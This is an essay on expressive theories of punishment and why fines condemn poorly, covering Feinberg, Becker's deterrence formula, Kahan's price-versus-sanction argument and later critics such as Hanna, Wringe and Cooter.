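# The expressive function of punishment and why fines condemn poorly

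## What a penalty is for and what it can say

A driver who overstays at a parking meter and a person convicted of theft may both have to pay the state $200, but only the thief has to hear a court call him a wrongdoer. The driver gets a ticket, and friends who hear about it will mostly sympathise. Expressive theories of punishment start from this difference. They hold that condemnation, a public judgment that an act was wrong and that the offender is to blame for it, is part of what punishment is, or part of what justifies it.

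The view that punishment expresses condemnation is fairly standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, last revised March 2026) describes punishment as something the authorities intend to be both burdensome and reprobative, meaning that it expresses disapproval. Parking tickets do not fit this description, because a city may want to discourage bad parking, or recover what it costs, without wanting to condemn anybody. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished such penalties from punishment in 1965, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* repeats his other examples, which include demotions and failing grades.

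### The aims of punishment

Writers on sentencing usually give punishment five aims. Deterrence discourages people from offending by making them fear the penalty. Retribution imposes a burden the offender deserves, whether or not any further good comes of it. Incapacitation prevents the offender from committing the crime again, usually by imprisoning him. Rehabilitation, or reform, is meant to change the offender so that he no longer wants to offend. Denunciation expresses the community's rejection of the act, and Canada's Criminal Code lists it among the purposes of a sentence.

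Deterrence and rehabilitation are easy to confuse because both lead a person to choose not to offend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by the person's reason for that choice. A deterred thief stops out of prudence, because he fears another fine. Rehabilitation changes a thief's moral motives, so that he would not steal even if nobody could catch him.

A fine serves some of these aims well and others badly. It can deter, and it can take from an offender something he deserves to lose. But it leaves him free to offend again, and it has no particular feature that would change his character. The dispute is over whether it can denounce what he did.

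### Five ways to owe money

A fine is one of several ways the law makes people pay. The table gives the ordinary case of each, though the details differ between legal systems and every row has exceptions.

| Payment | Who pays | To whom | For what | Finding of fault needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | A convicted offender | The state | A crime | Yes: a conviction, which for most serious crimes requires a guilty state of mind |
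| Civil or administrative penalty | A person or firm that broke a rule | The state or a regulator | The breach | Often no: proof of the breach may be enough |
| Damages | A defendant who caused a loss | The injured party | The loss | Usually, though some activities carry liability without fault |
| Tax | Anyone who earns, owns or buys the taxed thing | The state | Public revenue, and sometimes to discourage an activity | No |
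| Fee | Anyone who uses a service or wants a permit | The provider, often a public body | The service or the permission | No |

One punch can lead to both a criminal fine and civil damages. In a civil suit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the person wronged decides whether to go to court, and the dispute stays between her and the defendant. In a criminal case, the defendant must answer to the whole political community for what he did. That is one reason why a criminal fine ought to carry more blame than an equal award of damages.

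Taxes can be hard to tell from punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by intention. A government that taxes incomes wants money for roads and schools and would prefer to raise it without hurting anyone, whereas a punishment that hurt nobody would fail. This test works less well for a heavy tax on cigarettes, because the government wants smokers to feel the cost so that they smoke less. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a better test for such cases. It allows that taxes and penalties may both aim to discourage conduct, but says that punishment differs from them by condemning it. By this test the cigarette tax is not a punishment, since smokers pay it without being convicted of anything.

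### Becker's condition and the case for fines

The most influential economic account of punishment makes no use of condemnation. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. On this view, no special theory of the criminal mind is needed, because criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose.

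Write *Y* for what the offender gains, *f* for the money value of the punishment, *p* for the probability that he is caught and convicted, and *U* for the satisfaction he takes in a given sum. His expected satisfaction from the offence is then

*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to *Y* − *pf*. If he would otherwise have gained nothing, the penalty deters him when

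*p* × *f* > *Y*,

that is, when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a trader can make $1,000 by a fraud and stands a one in ten chance of conviction. A fine of $5,000 sounds severe, since it is five times what he made. It still leaves him with an expected profit of $500. Only a fine above $10,000 makes the fraud a bad bet.

The state can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by punishing more heavily the ones it catches. For a risk-neutral offender the two are interchangeable, but heavier punishment is cheaper because it requires less spending on police and courts. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that the state should catch very few offenders and impose ruinous penalties on them. Becker saw reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is enormous, and people who enjoy risk respond more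 to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Experienced judges had long thought that certainty deters more than severity, and the research that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites also suggests this.

None of this yet favours fines over prison, since *f* can stand for either once it has a money value. The preference comes from a second formula, which adds up what crime costs society:

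*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* · *p* · *f* · *O*.

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and *C* the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of the punishments, and *b* measures how much society as a whole loses for each dollar of burden on the offender. For a fine, *b* is about zero because the treasury receives what the offender pays, apart from the cost of collecting it. For prison, *b* is greater than one because the prisoner loses his wages and his freedom, nobody receives them, and taxpayers also pay for the guards and the building. By Becker's count, the United States spent about $1 billion a year on probation, parole and institutions in the mid-1960s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2012 Vera Institute of Justice study put the cost of prisons in 40 American states at $39 billion.

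So if a fine and a prison term would deter equally well, the fine costs less. Most economists who accept the deterrence condition accept this too, which is why they find the heavy use of prison puzzling. Becker added that a fine can compensate victims, while prison makes them pay again through their taxes. He thought this difference also explained why the public fears and shuns former prisoners but takes little interest in what he called "ex-finees".

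Fines are limited by poverty, because many offenders could never pay one large enough to deter a serious crime. Becker cited a study in which about half of those convicted of minor offences could not pay their fines. He concluded that courts should let offenders pay by instalments and use prison only for the debt that remains. In *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, David Friedman notes that if efficiency were all that mattered, fines would rank first, execution second and imprisonment third. He also describes a science-fiction story by Larry Niven in which the state avoids the problem of poverty by confiscating criminals' organs. Few people would want to live under that system, which suggests that cost per unit of deterrence is not all that matters in a punishment.

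Becker argued that, if conviction were certain, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence plus the cost of catching the offender. Such a fine would not stop every offence, and he did not want it to. Anyone who gained more than the fine from an offence should commit it and pay. He applied this to companies that conspire to restrain trade. If the conspiracy is worth more to its members than it costs everybody else, he thought the state should let it continue and collect the fine. Critics already complained that fines let people buy offences in the way they buy bread. Becker answered that every punishment does so, and that the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail.

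The reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. Becker accepted that criminal law would become a branch of the law of damages, and that an act would count as criminal only because the person who did it could not pay for the harm. He wrote that a rich man who buys a car in effect steals it and then pays a fine equal to its price. If he is right, "crime" means a kind of insolvency, and the courtroom verdict with which the thief's case began serves no purpose.

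### The expressive complaint

The expressive objection to fines is that they take money without clearly expressing blame, so the payer and the public can treat them as the cost of doing the act. If punishment is partly meant to declare that the act was wrong, a fine may deter effectively and still fail as a punishment.

For individuals, the claim that fines condemn poorly raises a question of fact, whether people really don't take fines as blame, and a question of policy, since the penalties they do take as blame may be crueller or far more expensive. The problem is harder with corporations, because a court can't imprison a company and can take little from it except money, and it is unclear whether a company can be blamed at all. With AI systems, it is even unclear whether there is anyone to receive the condemnation. Developers train such a system by assigning a number, the reward, to its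 behaviour, and a low reward makes that behaviour less likely in future. The reward comes without reasons, and it is an open question what the system learns from it beyond which behaviour gets a low reward.

The complaint that fines condemn poorly can be compatible with economics. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) suggests that the public may prefer prison because it values the condemnation that prison conveys, and that economists should count this value when they compare punishments. This value might then outweigh the extra cost of prison. Whether it does depends on how much people would give up for condemnation, so showing that fines are cheaper doesn't settle the question.

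### Price, sanction and social meaning

The standard definitions of a price and a sanction come from the legal scholar Robert Cooter's article "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which is summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a short review in *Regulation* magazine. A price is a payment required for doing something permitted, while a sanction is a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden. A $200 permit to park on the pavement and a $200 ticket for parking there cost the driver the same, but only the ticket implies that the car should not have been there.

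A sanction need not condemn anyone very much, as the ticket shows. Condemnation requires blame, and blame depends on what the person knew and intended. Cooter uses this to classify doubtful cases. A price normally rises with the harm done and does not depend on the payer's state of mind, while a sanction normally does depend on it and may stay the same however much harm follows. Becker's ideal fine depends only on harm and enforcement costs, so by Cooter's test it is a price, whatever it is called in the statute. Becker remarked that economists who write about harms such as pollution almost never mention motive.

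How people interpret a penalty matters more here than what it is called. The social meaning of an act or a penalty is what people in a given society generally understand it to express, whatever its author intended. In *Social Meaning and the Economic Analysis of Crime*, Dan Kahan (1998) puts the idea in terms economists can use. When people share norms, their actions convey information about what they value, and both offenders and the communities that punish them take that information into account.

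Lessig (1996), in *Social Meaning and Social Norms*, gives the example of Congressman Preston Brooks, who beat Senator Charles Sumner with a cane on the floor of the United States Senate in 1856. A mugging might have left the same bruises, but caning was how a master treated a slave, and everyone present knew it. A duel could have killed Sumner, but challenging him to one would have treated him as an equal.

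A penalty's social meaning can also change how well it works. Lessig compares two penalties for duelling. Under the threat of jail, a gentleman who refuses a challenge still looks like a coward. Barring duellists from public office might seem milder, but it gives him an honourable reason to refuse. He can say that he wants to remain eligible to serve, and observers can no longer be sure that he was afraid. Lessig uses the same approach to explain Kahan's view that people can see a fine either as condemnation or as the price of an activity. He concedes that social meanings are local, open to dispute and sometimes hard to know.

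## Condemnation and hard treatment as separate parts of punishment

If people can see the same fine either as condemnation or as a price, the burden a penalty imposes must be different from the blame it conveys. Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in his 1965 paper "The Expressive Function of Punishment", and most later writers on the subject start from it.

When Feinberg was writing, philosophers generally accepted a definition that they credited to Antony Flew, Stanley Benn and H. L. A. Hart. It defined punishment as hard treatment that a legal authority deliberately inflicts on someone for breaking a legal rule. Hard treatment is the burden itself, such as lost liberty or money, apart from any message it carries. According to *Punishment as Language* (Primoratz, 1989), Feinberg thought this definition was incomplete because a parking ticket fits it as well as a prison sentence does. He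 therefore added that punishment is "a conventional device" by which the authority, or the people it acts for, express resentment, indignation and the judgment that the act was wrong. He called this mixture of feeling and judgment condemnation.

Condemnation and hard treatment usually come together. A prison term conveys blame by locking someone up, and Feinberg wrote of the prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him". He thought imprisonment had this meaning by convention, much as champagne is the drink for celebrations and black is the colour of mourning. If that is right, a society could in principle condemn people by some other means.

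Fines are hard to place in this scheme. Feinberg gave stiff fines as an example of hard treatment, but he said only that symbolic significance was "largely missing" from mere penalties, and he attached it to types of penalty rather than to particular cases. Hanna (2007), in *Say What?*, sees a difficulty in the fact that a punitive fine and a non-punitive charge may take the same sum, and would distinguish them by whether the authority wants the payer to suffer. This is similar to the test that separates taxes from punishments by intention, and the cigarette tax is a problem for both.

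### What condemnation does

Feinberg listed four things that punishment can do only because it condemns: authoritative disavowal, symbolic non-acquiescence, vindication of the law and absolution of others.

In authoritative disavowal, those in power make clear that they did not approve of an act. Suppose a soldier fires across a border without orders. His government could pay for the damage and still leave its neighbour wondering whether it was secretly pleased. Punishing him removes much of that doubt. In symbolic non-acquiescence, a whole community similarly punishes a wrong so that its members don't seem to go along with it. Feinberg discussed a Texas law that permitted a husband to kill a man he found in the act of adultery with his wife. Engen (2014), in *Communication, Expression, and the Justification of Punishment*, quotes his suggestion that people who wanted such killings punished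 felt that, by allowing them, the state was expressing a wholly wrong attitude on behalf of every citizen.

A law needs vindication when people have begun to doubt that it is in force, as they soon do if officials never enforce it. Officials show that they still mean it by punishing somebody under it. Absolution works through the finding of guilt. If cash vanishes from a safe to which five clerks have the key, convicting one of them lifts suspicion from the other four. Making all five share the loss would replace the money but leave all of them under suspicion.

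Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls*, doubts that any of this helps to justify punishment. The Texas law was expressive too, since it conveyed local views about marriage. Supporters of hanging say it declares the value of the victim's life, and opponents say refusing to hang declares the value of life in general. Both may be right about what their policy expresses, but they still have to argue about which policy is better. Feinberg could accept much of this. Primoratz reads Feinberg's paper as an analysis of what punishment is, neutral between competing views of what justifies it.

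### Strict liability and disguised punishment

Feinberg used his distinction to explain a common attitude to strict liability, which is liability without proof that the defendant intended the breach or was careless. According to *Feinberg on punishment*, Michael Green's course notes at Pomona College, people tolerate strict liability when the penalty is a fine but object when it is imprisonment. For example, a grocer might sell contaminated milk that no reasonable test would have detected. A fine gives him a reason to change his supplier and need not imply that he is a bad man. A prison term conveys blame whether or not the judge intends it, so it would falsely imply that he is to blame. A large fine might be a heavier burden on him than a weekend in jail, which suggests that the objection to jailing him does not rest on the burden alone.

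This explanation works only if fines ordinarily convey little blame, so the complaint against fines was part of Feinberg's theory from the start. According to Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, he even assumed that fines are not punishments. That assumption is too strong as a general rule, because a criminal fine follows a conviction.

People facing punishment can usually demand a trial, a lawyer and proof of guilt, so a government that wants to avoid these safeguards has a motive to call the punishment something else. Feinberg's test is whether the measure condemns, whatever its official name. According to the Pomona College notes, he used his theory to expose attempts of this kind. Suppose a government cancels the pensions of everyone who belongs to an unpopular party. If losing the pension brands them as disloyal, the state has punished them without a trial. Suspending the driving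 licence of someone who has started to have seizures also imposes a serious burden, but it blames nobody. Many cases will be less clear, and a government that has disguised a punishment will deny that it meant to condemn anyone.

### A ritual that condemns and does nothing else

Feinberg also asked whether a society could condemn criminals without subjecting them to hard treatment. He imagined an elaborate public ritual, drawing on religion, music and drama, in which the community condemned a criminal so solemnly that nobody could doubt its sincerity. Further hard treatment would then add nothing to the message, and the criminal could go free.

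All four functions that Feinberg listed would survive this change. People who watched the ritual would learn that the state disavowed the act, that their community refused to accept it, that the law was still in force and that this man, rather than his neighbours, was to blame. The change would remove the fear of prison, the protection that comes from locking up dangerous people, and any suffering the man deserved beyond his disgrace. Those may be excellent reasons for prison, but deterrence theorists and retributivists already gave them, and an expressive theory needs a reason of its own.

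Feinberg observed that the ritual would still hurt, because condemnation is painful in itself and employers who had watched might refuse to hire the man. But that pain comes with being blamed, and the ritual raises the question of what justifies inflicting any more. Feinberg suggested that the problem of justifying punishment might really be the problem of justifying "our particular symbols of infamy".

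Skillen thinks Feinberg could ask this question only because he had misdescribed the symbols. Suppose a society makes convicted people hear a speech of denunciation and then wear green stripes. The clothes are no uglier than anyone else's, but everybody shuns the people who wear them. The shunning is then the punishment, and the stripes are a code that some other mark could replace. Fearing the stripes themselves would be a phobia, but fearing prison would not. Black was also neutral until people chose it for mourning, whereas losing money, years of freedom or a part of one's body never was. In Skillen's view, these losses "embody punitive hostility, they do not merely 'symbolize' it".

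Skillen lists lost money alongside lost liberty, so by this argument a fine should have some natural power to condemn. Critics of fines, however, have separate reasons for thinking that money condemns weakly. Skillen did not mean the argument as a defence of punishment. A prisoner who experiences hostility is likely to resent his treatment, and resentment leaves little room for remorse. The form of a punishment may also contradict its message, as when a parent smacks a child for hitting smaller children.

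Hanna replies that Skillen's claim is true but trivial, because punishment is obviously well suited to expressing punitive hostility. The dispute is about whether anyone should express such hostility, and condemnation may not require it. Hanna grants that human nature rules out some conventions, since it would be hard to condemn murderers by giving them something they enjoy. But several other treatments might express condemnation, and choosing among them would still be a matter of convention.

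Vogt (2021) has since defended the idea of a natural meaning in *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment*. He takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that smoke means fire even though nobody agreed that it should. Vogt argues that, in this sense, crime means a denial of freedom and punishment means an affirmation of it. He presents this as an ideal and thinks criminal justice in most countries falls short of it.

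### Primoratz on punishment as language

Primoratz divides expressive theories according to whether they value condemnation for its effects. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought punishment satisfies the public's healthy hatred of criminals. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought it strengthens the shared feelings that hold a society together, and the philosopher A. C. Ewing thought it teaches people that crimes are wrong. All three value condemnation mainly for its effects on people other than the offender.

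Primoratz turns an old objection to deterrence against theories that justify punishment by the effects of its message on the public. If those effects are what justify punishment, the public only has to believe that a guilty person was punished. A state could then punish an innocent man whom everyone thought guilty, or fake a murderer's punishment and let him go. Jeremy Bentham accepted this point for deterrence, writing that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as well, it would be foolish or cruel to hang him in person. A convincing effigy would also satisfy hatred, restore solidarity and teach morals.

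Primoratz himself holds that condemning a crime is right in itself. When the state punishes a thief, it upholds the law against theft and the owner's right to his property, whether or not anybody behaves better afterwards. If the state made no effort to catch thieves, people would have to conclude that theft was not really a crime there, though one thief's escape does not put the law in doubt. A false conviction can't uphold the law, however many people believe it, because condemnation has to be true and deserved.

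This explains why a legal system must condemn crimes, but not why it should do so by imprisoning people. Primoratz recognised that Hart had already asked why a solemn public statement would not be enough.

### Why words might not be enough

The difficulty can be laid out in four steps.

1. A community is justified in condemning people who commit serious wrongs.
2. Words can condemn. A judge can tell an offender in open court that he did wrong and is to blame for it.
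3. Hard treatment makes people suffer, and a state needs a good reason to cause more suffering than its purpose requires.
4. So a reason to condemn offenders is not yet a reason to impose hard treatment on them.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that if the aim of punishment is expression, we could just as well "say it with flowers", or perhaps with weeds. Matt Matravers objected that flowers usually express something else. Hanna points out that this objection only describes the present convention, which needs defending because it makes people suffer.

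Antony Duff justifies hard treatment by arguing that punishment should be a kind of secular penance. When a court censures an offender, it wants him to accept that he did wrong, and Duff thinks that anyone who truly accepts this will repent. Repentance takes time and attention, and most people are easily distracted from it. A burden such as community service keeps the offender's mind on what he did. It also lets him make a weightier apology than words could, because he has to give something up. Duff hopes that repentance will lead the offender to reform and reconcile with his victim. Duff's model is mediation, in which an offender meets the victim and agrees to make amends. He counts this as punishment because it is meant to cause the pain of remorse.

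Hanna thinks Duff treats suffering as an aim of criticism when it is only a sign that the criticism has been understood. Someone who criticises a friend wants him to see what he did and to feel differently about it. If the friend is then miserable, that is evidence he has understood, and a decent critic will try to comfort him. Similarly, a burdensome apology impresses people because it shows how much the offender wants to make amends. A court could give an offender time and a structure for thinking about his crime without wanting him to suffer.

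Wringe, in *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment*, adds that remorse causes only some of the pain of punishment. Prisoners also suffer from separation from their families and the humiliation of constant surveillance, which need have nothing to do with regret. Wringe also thinks the literature on restorative justice suggests that meeting a victim often produces more remorse than ordinary hard treatment does. Duff's theory therefore supports mediation and community service much better than it supports prison. It does little to support fines, because an offender can pay one quickly without thinking about what he did.

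Andrew von Hirsch made a more modest claim in *Censure and Sanctions* (1993). He held that censure gives people a moral reason not to offend, and that hard treatment adds a prudential reason, based on self-interest. The prudential reason supplements the moral one for someone who already sees that stealing is wrong but might still give in to temptation. This view fits the four steps above because von Hirsch does not claim that condemnation requires suffering. Hanna accordingly treats von Hirsch as appealing to good consequences as well as to the need for criticism.

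The supplement is hard to keep small. Wringe reports Duff's worry that hard treatment heavy enough to deter people may fail to respect their autonomy, because it threatens them when it should persuade them. A $50 fine on top of a reprimand might be enough for a shoplifter who is already half persuaded. A professional thief, as Becker expected, will multiply the fine by his chance of being caught. If the state keeps raising the fine until he stops, the fine deters him, and the censure only accompanies it.

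Jean Hampton's theory makes hard treatment part of the message. In her view, a serious wrong expresses the false claim that the victim is worth less than the person who wronged her. A rapist, for example, treats a woman as an object he is entitled to use. She loses no worth, but she may look and feel as if she had, and Hampton calls this appearance diminishment. Punishment removes it by humbling the man who acted as her master. In Hampton's words, the message is "What you did to her, she can do to you. So you're equal." She thought a judge who only announced that the victim was the offender's equal would accomplish almost nothing.

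Hurd (2005), in *Expressing Doubts About Expressivism*, described the idea that punishment contradicts the social meaning of a crime as the theory then in vogue. It fits rape and hate crimes well but other crimes less well, because, as Hanna notes, many wrongdoers are indifferent to their victims' worth, and Wringe points out that most criminals try to keep anyone from learning what they did. The "can" in Hampton's slogan is also ambiguous. It seems irrelevant if it means that the victim has the power to hurt the offender, and it assumes what Hampton has to prove if it means that she is permitted to. David Dolinko went further, arguing that even if hurting someone would correct a false moral claim, it doesn't follow that hurting him is permissible. Whether punishment raises a victim's standing is also a factual question, which Kenworthey Bilz has tested in experiments.

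The simplest answer is that people take only hard treatment seriously. Primoratz compares punishment to a poster on a billboard in a busy street, meant for the victim and the public as well as the criminal. He thinks they would all find a purely verbal response to violent crime half-hearted. If a state with police and prisons answered a murder with only a statement of disapproval, it would seem not to recognise a right to life at all. John Kleinig likewise appeals to the common experience that face-to-face blame does not convey how serious a wrong was.

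Primoratz also argues that society must translate its condemnation into the language of self-interest, because many criminals ignore words but all of them understand their own interests. It's doubtful that this translation still conveys condemnation. A thief who cares only about his own interests will learn from six months in jail that theft harms them. He could have learned the same from a price on theft, and he may still see nothing wrong with stealing.

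Hanna's reply to Primoratz and Kleinig distinguishes two meanings of a "serious" response. If a serious response is one that makes the offender suffer a great deal, they are relying on ordinary retributivism, and the appeal to expression adds nothing to it. If it is one that expresses strong criticism, they still have to show that only punishment could express it.

### Hanna's case against expressive retributivism

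Hanna's paper argues more broadly against what he calls expressive retributivism, the view that offenders deserve punishment because nothing else criticises them enough. This view depends on three claims: that a community must criticise wrongdoers, that punishment expresses criticism, and that some wrongs call for a degree of criticism that only punishment can express.

Duff and Primoratz treat the need to criticise wrongdoers almost as a point of logic. They think someone who calls fraud a serious wrong but keeps quiet when a colleague commits it can't really have meant what he said. Hanna answers that such a person might understand what "wrong" means and still be indifferent to the fraud, or even pleased by it. That would make him morally perverse, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself. The disagreement matters little, because Hanna accepts that there may be a moral duty to criticise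 wrongdoers, and that punishment expresses criticism, provided we recognise that it does so by convention.

Hanna rejects the claim that only punishment can condemn crime adequately. Its defenders usually consider only two alternatives, words and doing nothing, and find both inadequate. Hanna thinks they overlook most of the options. Police can show how gravely the community regards an offence by the effort they put into investigating it. The law can require a full trial for the worst offences. At conviction, a court can describe the crime in detail and say what made it worse. It can order the offender to compensate the victim and pay for the investigation, put him on probation, forbid him to approach the victim, or even confine him. Most of these go well beyond words, and a court could impose them without wanting the offender to suffer, while trying to keep his suffering small.

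One objection is that an investigation begins before anyone knows who is guilty, and it would be unfair to criticise a suspect. Hanna replies that the criticism is aimed at whoever committed the crime, and that a conviction then identifies that person. He admits that suspects feel some stigma anyway. Courts often count pre-trial custody towards a sentence, and Hanna thinks they could similarly count this early stigma as part of the criticism a guilty person receives.

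Hanna's argument relies on the claim that punishment always aims at suffering. He defends it by comparing prison with quarantine. Both keep people locked in, but doctors try to make quarantine bearable, while the authorities imprison offenders partly to make them suffer. If that is right, confinement without this aim is not punishment. Wringe disagrees and says that a court that fines a man too rich to notice has still punished him, though perhaps not effectively. On that view, several of Hanna's alternatives are milder punishments.

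Even on Hanna's own definition, a man who spends five years in comfortable confinement has lost five years. Hanna has a good argument that the state need not try to hurt people to condemn them, but he has not shown that it could condemn them adequately without imposing a heavy burden, which is what most people who ask "why not just say it?" want to know. His example of compensation has a further problem, because an award of damages now carries less blame than a criminal fine of the same size. Hanna says that compensation could express strong criticism "given suitable conventions", but he doesn't explain how a society would come to adopt them.

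### Offenders who do not listen

Some offenders ignore the blame, misunderstand it, or understand it and reject it. How much this matters for expressive theories depends on who the condemnation is for. Expressing condemnation means showing it, whether or not anyone takes it in. Engen gives the example of a castaway on a desert island who expresses his need by screaming for help, although nobody hears him. Communicating condemnation means addressing it to the offender as someone who can understand it and respond. Denouncing the offender, in Wringe's sense, means addressing the condemnation to the public. There are therefore three different tests of whether a fine condemns.

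| What the state does | Who must be able to understand | When a fine would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses condemnation | Nobody in particular | When the state condemns the offender by imposing the fine |
| Communicates condemnation | The offender | When he can see that the fine blames him |
| Denounces the offender | The public | When other people can learn of the fine and see it as blame |

Engen argues that communicative theories of punishment fail because of unreceptive offenders. He is responding to Duff's theory and to an earlier one from 1984, in which Hampton compared punishment to an electrified fence. The shock keeps people away from forbidden conduct, and those able to reflect can also work out that the fence is there for a moral reason. Duff and Hampton both knew that punishment often fails to teach or reform anyone, but they argued that the state can be justified in trying,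 much as a law graduate who fails the bar exam was not wrong to sit it.

But whether an attempt is reasonable depends on its chance of success. The graduate would have no reason to sit an exam written in a language she couldn't read. If punishment is an attempt to reach the offender, the state has the least reason to punish the most hardened criminals, because they are the least likely to be reached. Yet almost everyone thinks the state has as much reason to punish them as it has to punish anyone else.

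Duff and Hampton can answer that the state owes victims and offenders the attempt to communicate, whatever its chances of success. Duff says that nothing could be a morally adequate ground for treating a person as beyond redemption. Primoratz finds this "almost otherworldly" when he applies it to the war criminals Klaus Barbie and Andrija Artukovic, to whom he thinks we owe nothing of the kind. Engen replies that nobody can attempt what she believes to be impossible. If a woman jumps up and down outside the Parthenon and says she is trying to leap over it, although she is certain she can't, people will think she is joking. Engen believes that if psychologists could predict with certainty which murderers would never repent, courts would still have reason to punish them but couldn't describe the punishment as an attempt to communicate.

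The argument depends on this last intuition, but many people would want an unrepentant murderer in prison because he is dangerous, which has little to do with condemnation. Real courts are also never in the position Engen describes because, as Wringe observes, most people are too unpredictable for anyone to be sure what would bring them to remorse.

Engen instead justifies punishment as the community's expression of condemnation. Expressing condemnation is largely up to the community, so a deaf or scornful offender can't prevent it. Victims may also be owed it, since a state affirms their rights by condemning the people who violated those rights. Engen suggests that condemnation should take the form of hard treatment because all citizens must be able to recognise what is expressed on their behalf. They would not recognise a large gift of money to a murderer as condemnation, and they might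 wonder whether the state took the murder seriously if its response involved no hard treatment. Engen offers this argument only as a sketch. It also requires citizens to be able to tell what the state is expressing, whereas the castaway's scream did not need anyone to understand it.

Wringe makes the public's role explicit. If expression needed no audience, as the philosopher Joshua Glasgow has proposed, citizens could show their hostility without imprisoning anyone, by burning an offender's effigy or spitting on his photograph. If the message were meant for the offender alone, a judge could deliver it in private and spare him the public shame that makes it harder to rebuild his life. Yet trials are open, convictions go on the record, and in some places people lose jobs or the right to vote because of them. Wringe thinks denunciation explains this publicity best, because a message meant for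 the public has to be visible to it. A fine could meet this requirement if it appeared in the public record, but not if the offender paid it under a confidential agreement.

Wringe argues that the same reasoning justifies hard treatment. A public denunciation is pointless if people don't take it seriously, and he holds that in societies like ours they won't unless some hard treatment comes with it. He allows that there could be communities where words were enough. His argument depends on how audiences react, but he gives no measurements of this, so it remains open how much hard treatment the public needs to see. He accepts that states might be justified in spending less on punishment than they do.

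Primoratz's objection about effigies also seems to apply here. If the public is the audience, a convincingly faked sentence would denounce a crime as well as a real one. Wringe could say that the state has a duty not to deceive its citizens, but that duty would have to come from outside the theory of denunciation.

Duff objects that denunciation uses the offender merely as a means of addressing other people. Wringe replies that the offender usually belongs to the public the state is addressing, so the message is for him as well. He may also be able to consent to it. Even a burglar may want the state to affirm respect for property, since otherwise he could not enjoy what he has stolen in peace. The reply is weaker for a foreign visitor, who can suffer the hard treatment without belonging to the community the state is addressing.

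## The argument that a fine states a price

Wringe's defence of punishment depends on what the public takes seriously, which he did not try to measure. Dan Kahan made the more definite claim that the American public sees imprisonment as condemnation but often sees a fine as a price.

Kahan (1996), in *What Do Alternative Sanctions Mean?*, tried to explain why American jurisdictions resisted replacing prison with fines and community service when so many academics and reformers supported these alternatives. *Shaming Punishments*, an encyclopedia entry that makes the same argument, reports that violent offenders made up less than half of the American prison population at the time, and that nearly half of the other prisoners were serving less than two years. Experts had long said that such short terms deter no better than cheaper penalties. Legislators still lengthened many prison terms and began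 to imprison people for federal white-collar crimes that courts had traditionally punished with fines and probation.

On Becker's theory this is simply waste. Kahan thought the public was getting something for its money, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The public expects punishment to condemn crime, as well as to deter it and to make offenders suffer as they deserve.
2. A penalty condemns only if it takes away something whose loss people conventionally regard as a disgrace.
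3. In the United States, losing one's liberty to a court is a disgrace of this kind.
4. Losing money is not, because people pay money every day for things they are allowed to do.
5. So when a court fines an offender instead of imprisoning him, people may think that anyone willing to pay may commit the offence.
6. So the public will resist fines as a substitute for prison, even if they deter equally well.

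The word "conventionally" matters, because losing liberty is not always a disgrace. *Shaming Punishments* points out that a conscript can lose as much liberty as a prisoner, but nobody thinks the conscript is being punished. The entry traces the meaning of prison to the early American republic. Colonial courts had used the whipping post and the pillory, but after the Revolution Americans associated physical pain with the way masters disciplined servants and slaves. Taking away liberty seemed a better way to punish citizens, since liberty was what they had in common. Kahan used the same idea to explain why Americans have kept rejecting proposals to bring back corporal punishment. If the public wanted only suffering, it should have no objection to whipping.

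According to the entry, a fine added to a prison term clearly punishes the offender for something forbidden, but a fine that replaces prison is ambiguous because it sometimes suggests that society has put a price on the act. A high price also hurts the buyer, but "we do not condemn someone for buying what we are willing to sell".

Community service condemns poorly for a different reason than fines do. Paying money is morally neutral, but people admire those who fit smoke detectors in nursing homes or repair run-down housing for the poor. When a judge sentences an offender to such work, the public finds it hard to believe that the law takes his crime seriously. The sentence also insults volunteers who do the same work, and the people they help, by treating the work as fit for criminals.

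Kahan's claim is awkward for Duff, who favoured community service because it keeps an offender's mind on what he did. Both claims could be true, since Duff was thinking mainly of the offender and Kahan of the public. But Kahan's claim can't hold for all unpaid work. *Shaming Punishments* reports that Hoboken, New Jersey, makes people who urinate in public clean the city's streets, and it counts this among the penalties that do condemn. Cleaning streets is also useful work, but here it seems to condemn because it fits the offence and other people can see the offender doing it. Kahan at first recommended shaming penalties like this one to replace short prison terms, but he later withdrew his support.

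### The jump in cost

Kahan's argument is about what people think a payment means. Robert Cooter had already compared how prices and sanctions affect behaviour in a 1984 article, and the main difference is in how they raise the cost of an act.

Suppose a town wants factories to put less waste into its river. It could charge $1,000 for every tonne, and a manager would then dump whatever cost more than that to treat. Or it could let each factory dump 100 tonnes for free, forbid any more, and fine a factory $500,000 for going over the limit. The 101st tonne would then cost a factory $500,000 instead of $1,000.

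The charge is a price, and factories will respond to small changes in it. If the town raises it from $1,000 to $1,200 a tonne, they will start treating the waste that costs between those amounts to treat. Raising the fine to $600,000 would change very little, because hardly any factory valued dumping an extra tonne at close to $500,000. But if the town lowers the limit to 90 tonnes, nearly every factory that was dumping 100 will cut back. In *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, Cooter (1998) argues more generally that many people respond when the law changes what it requires, and relatively few respond when it changes the size of a sanction or how often officials impose it. He wrote in 1984 that "most people conform to a reasonable obligation backed by a reasonable sanction".

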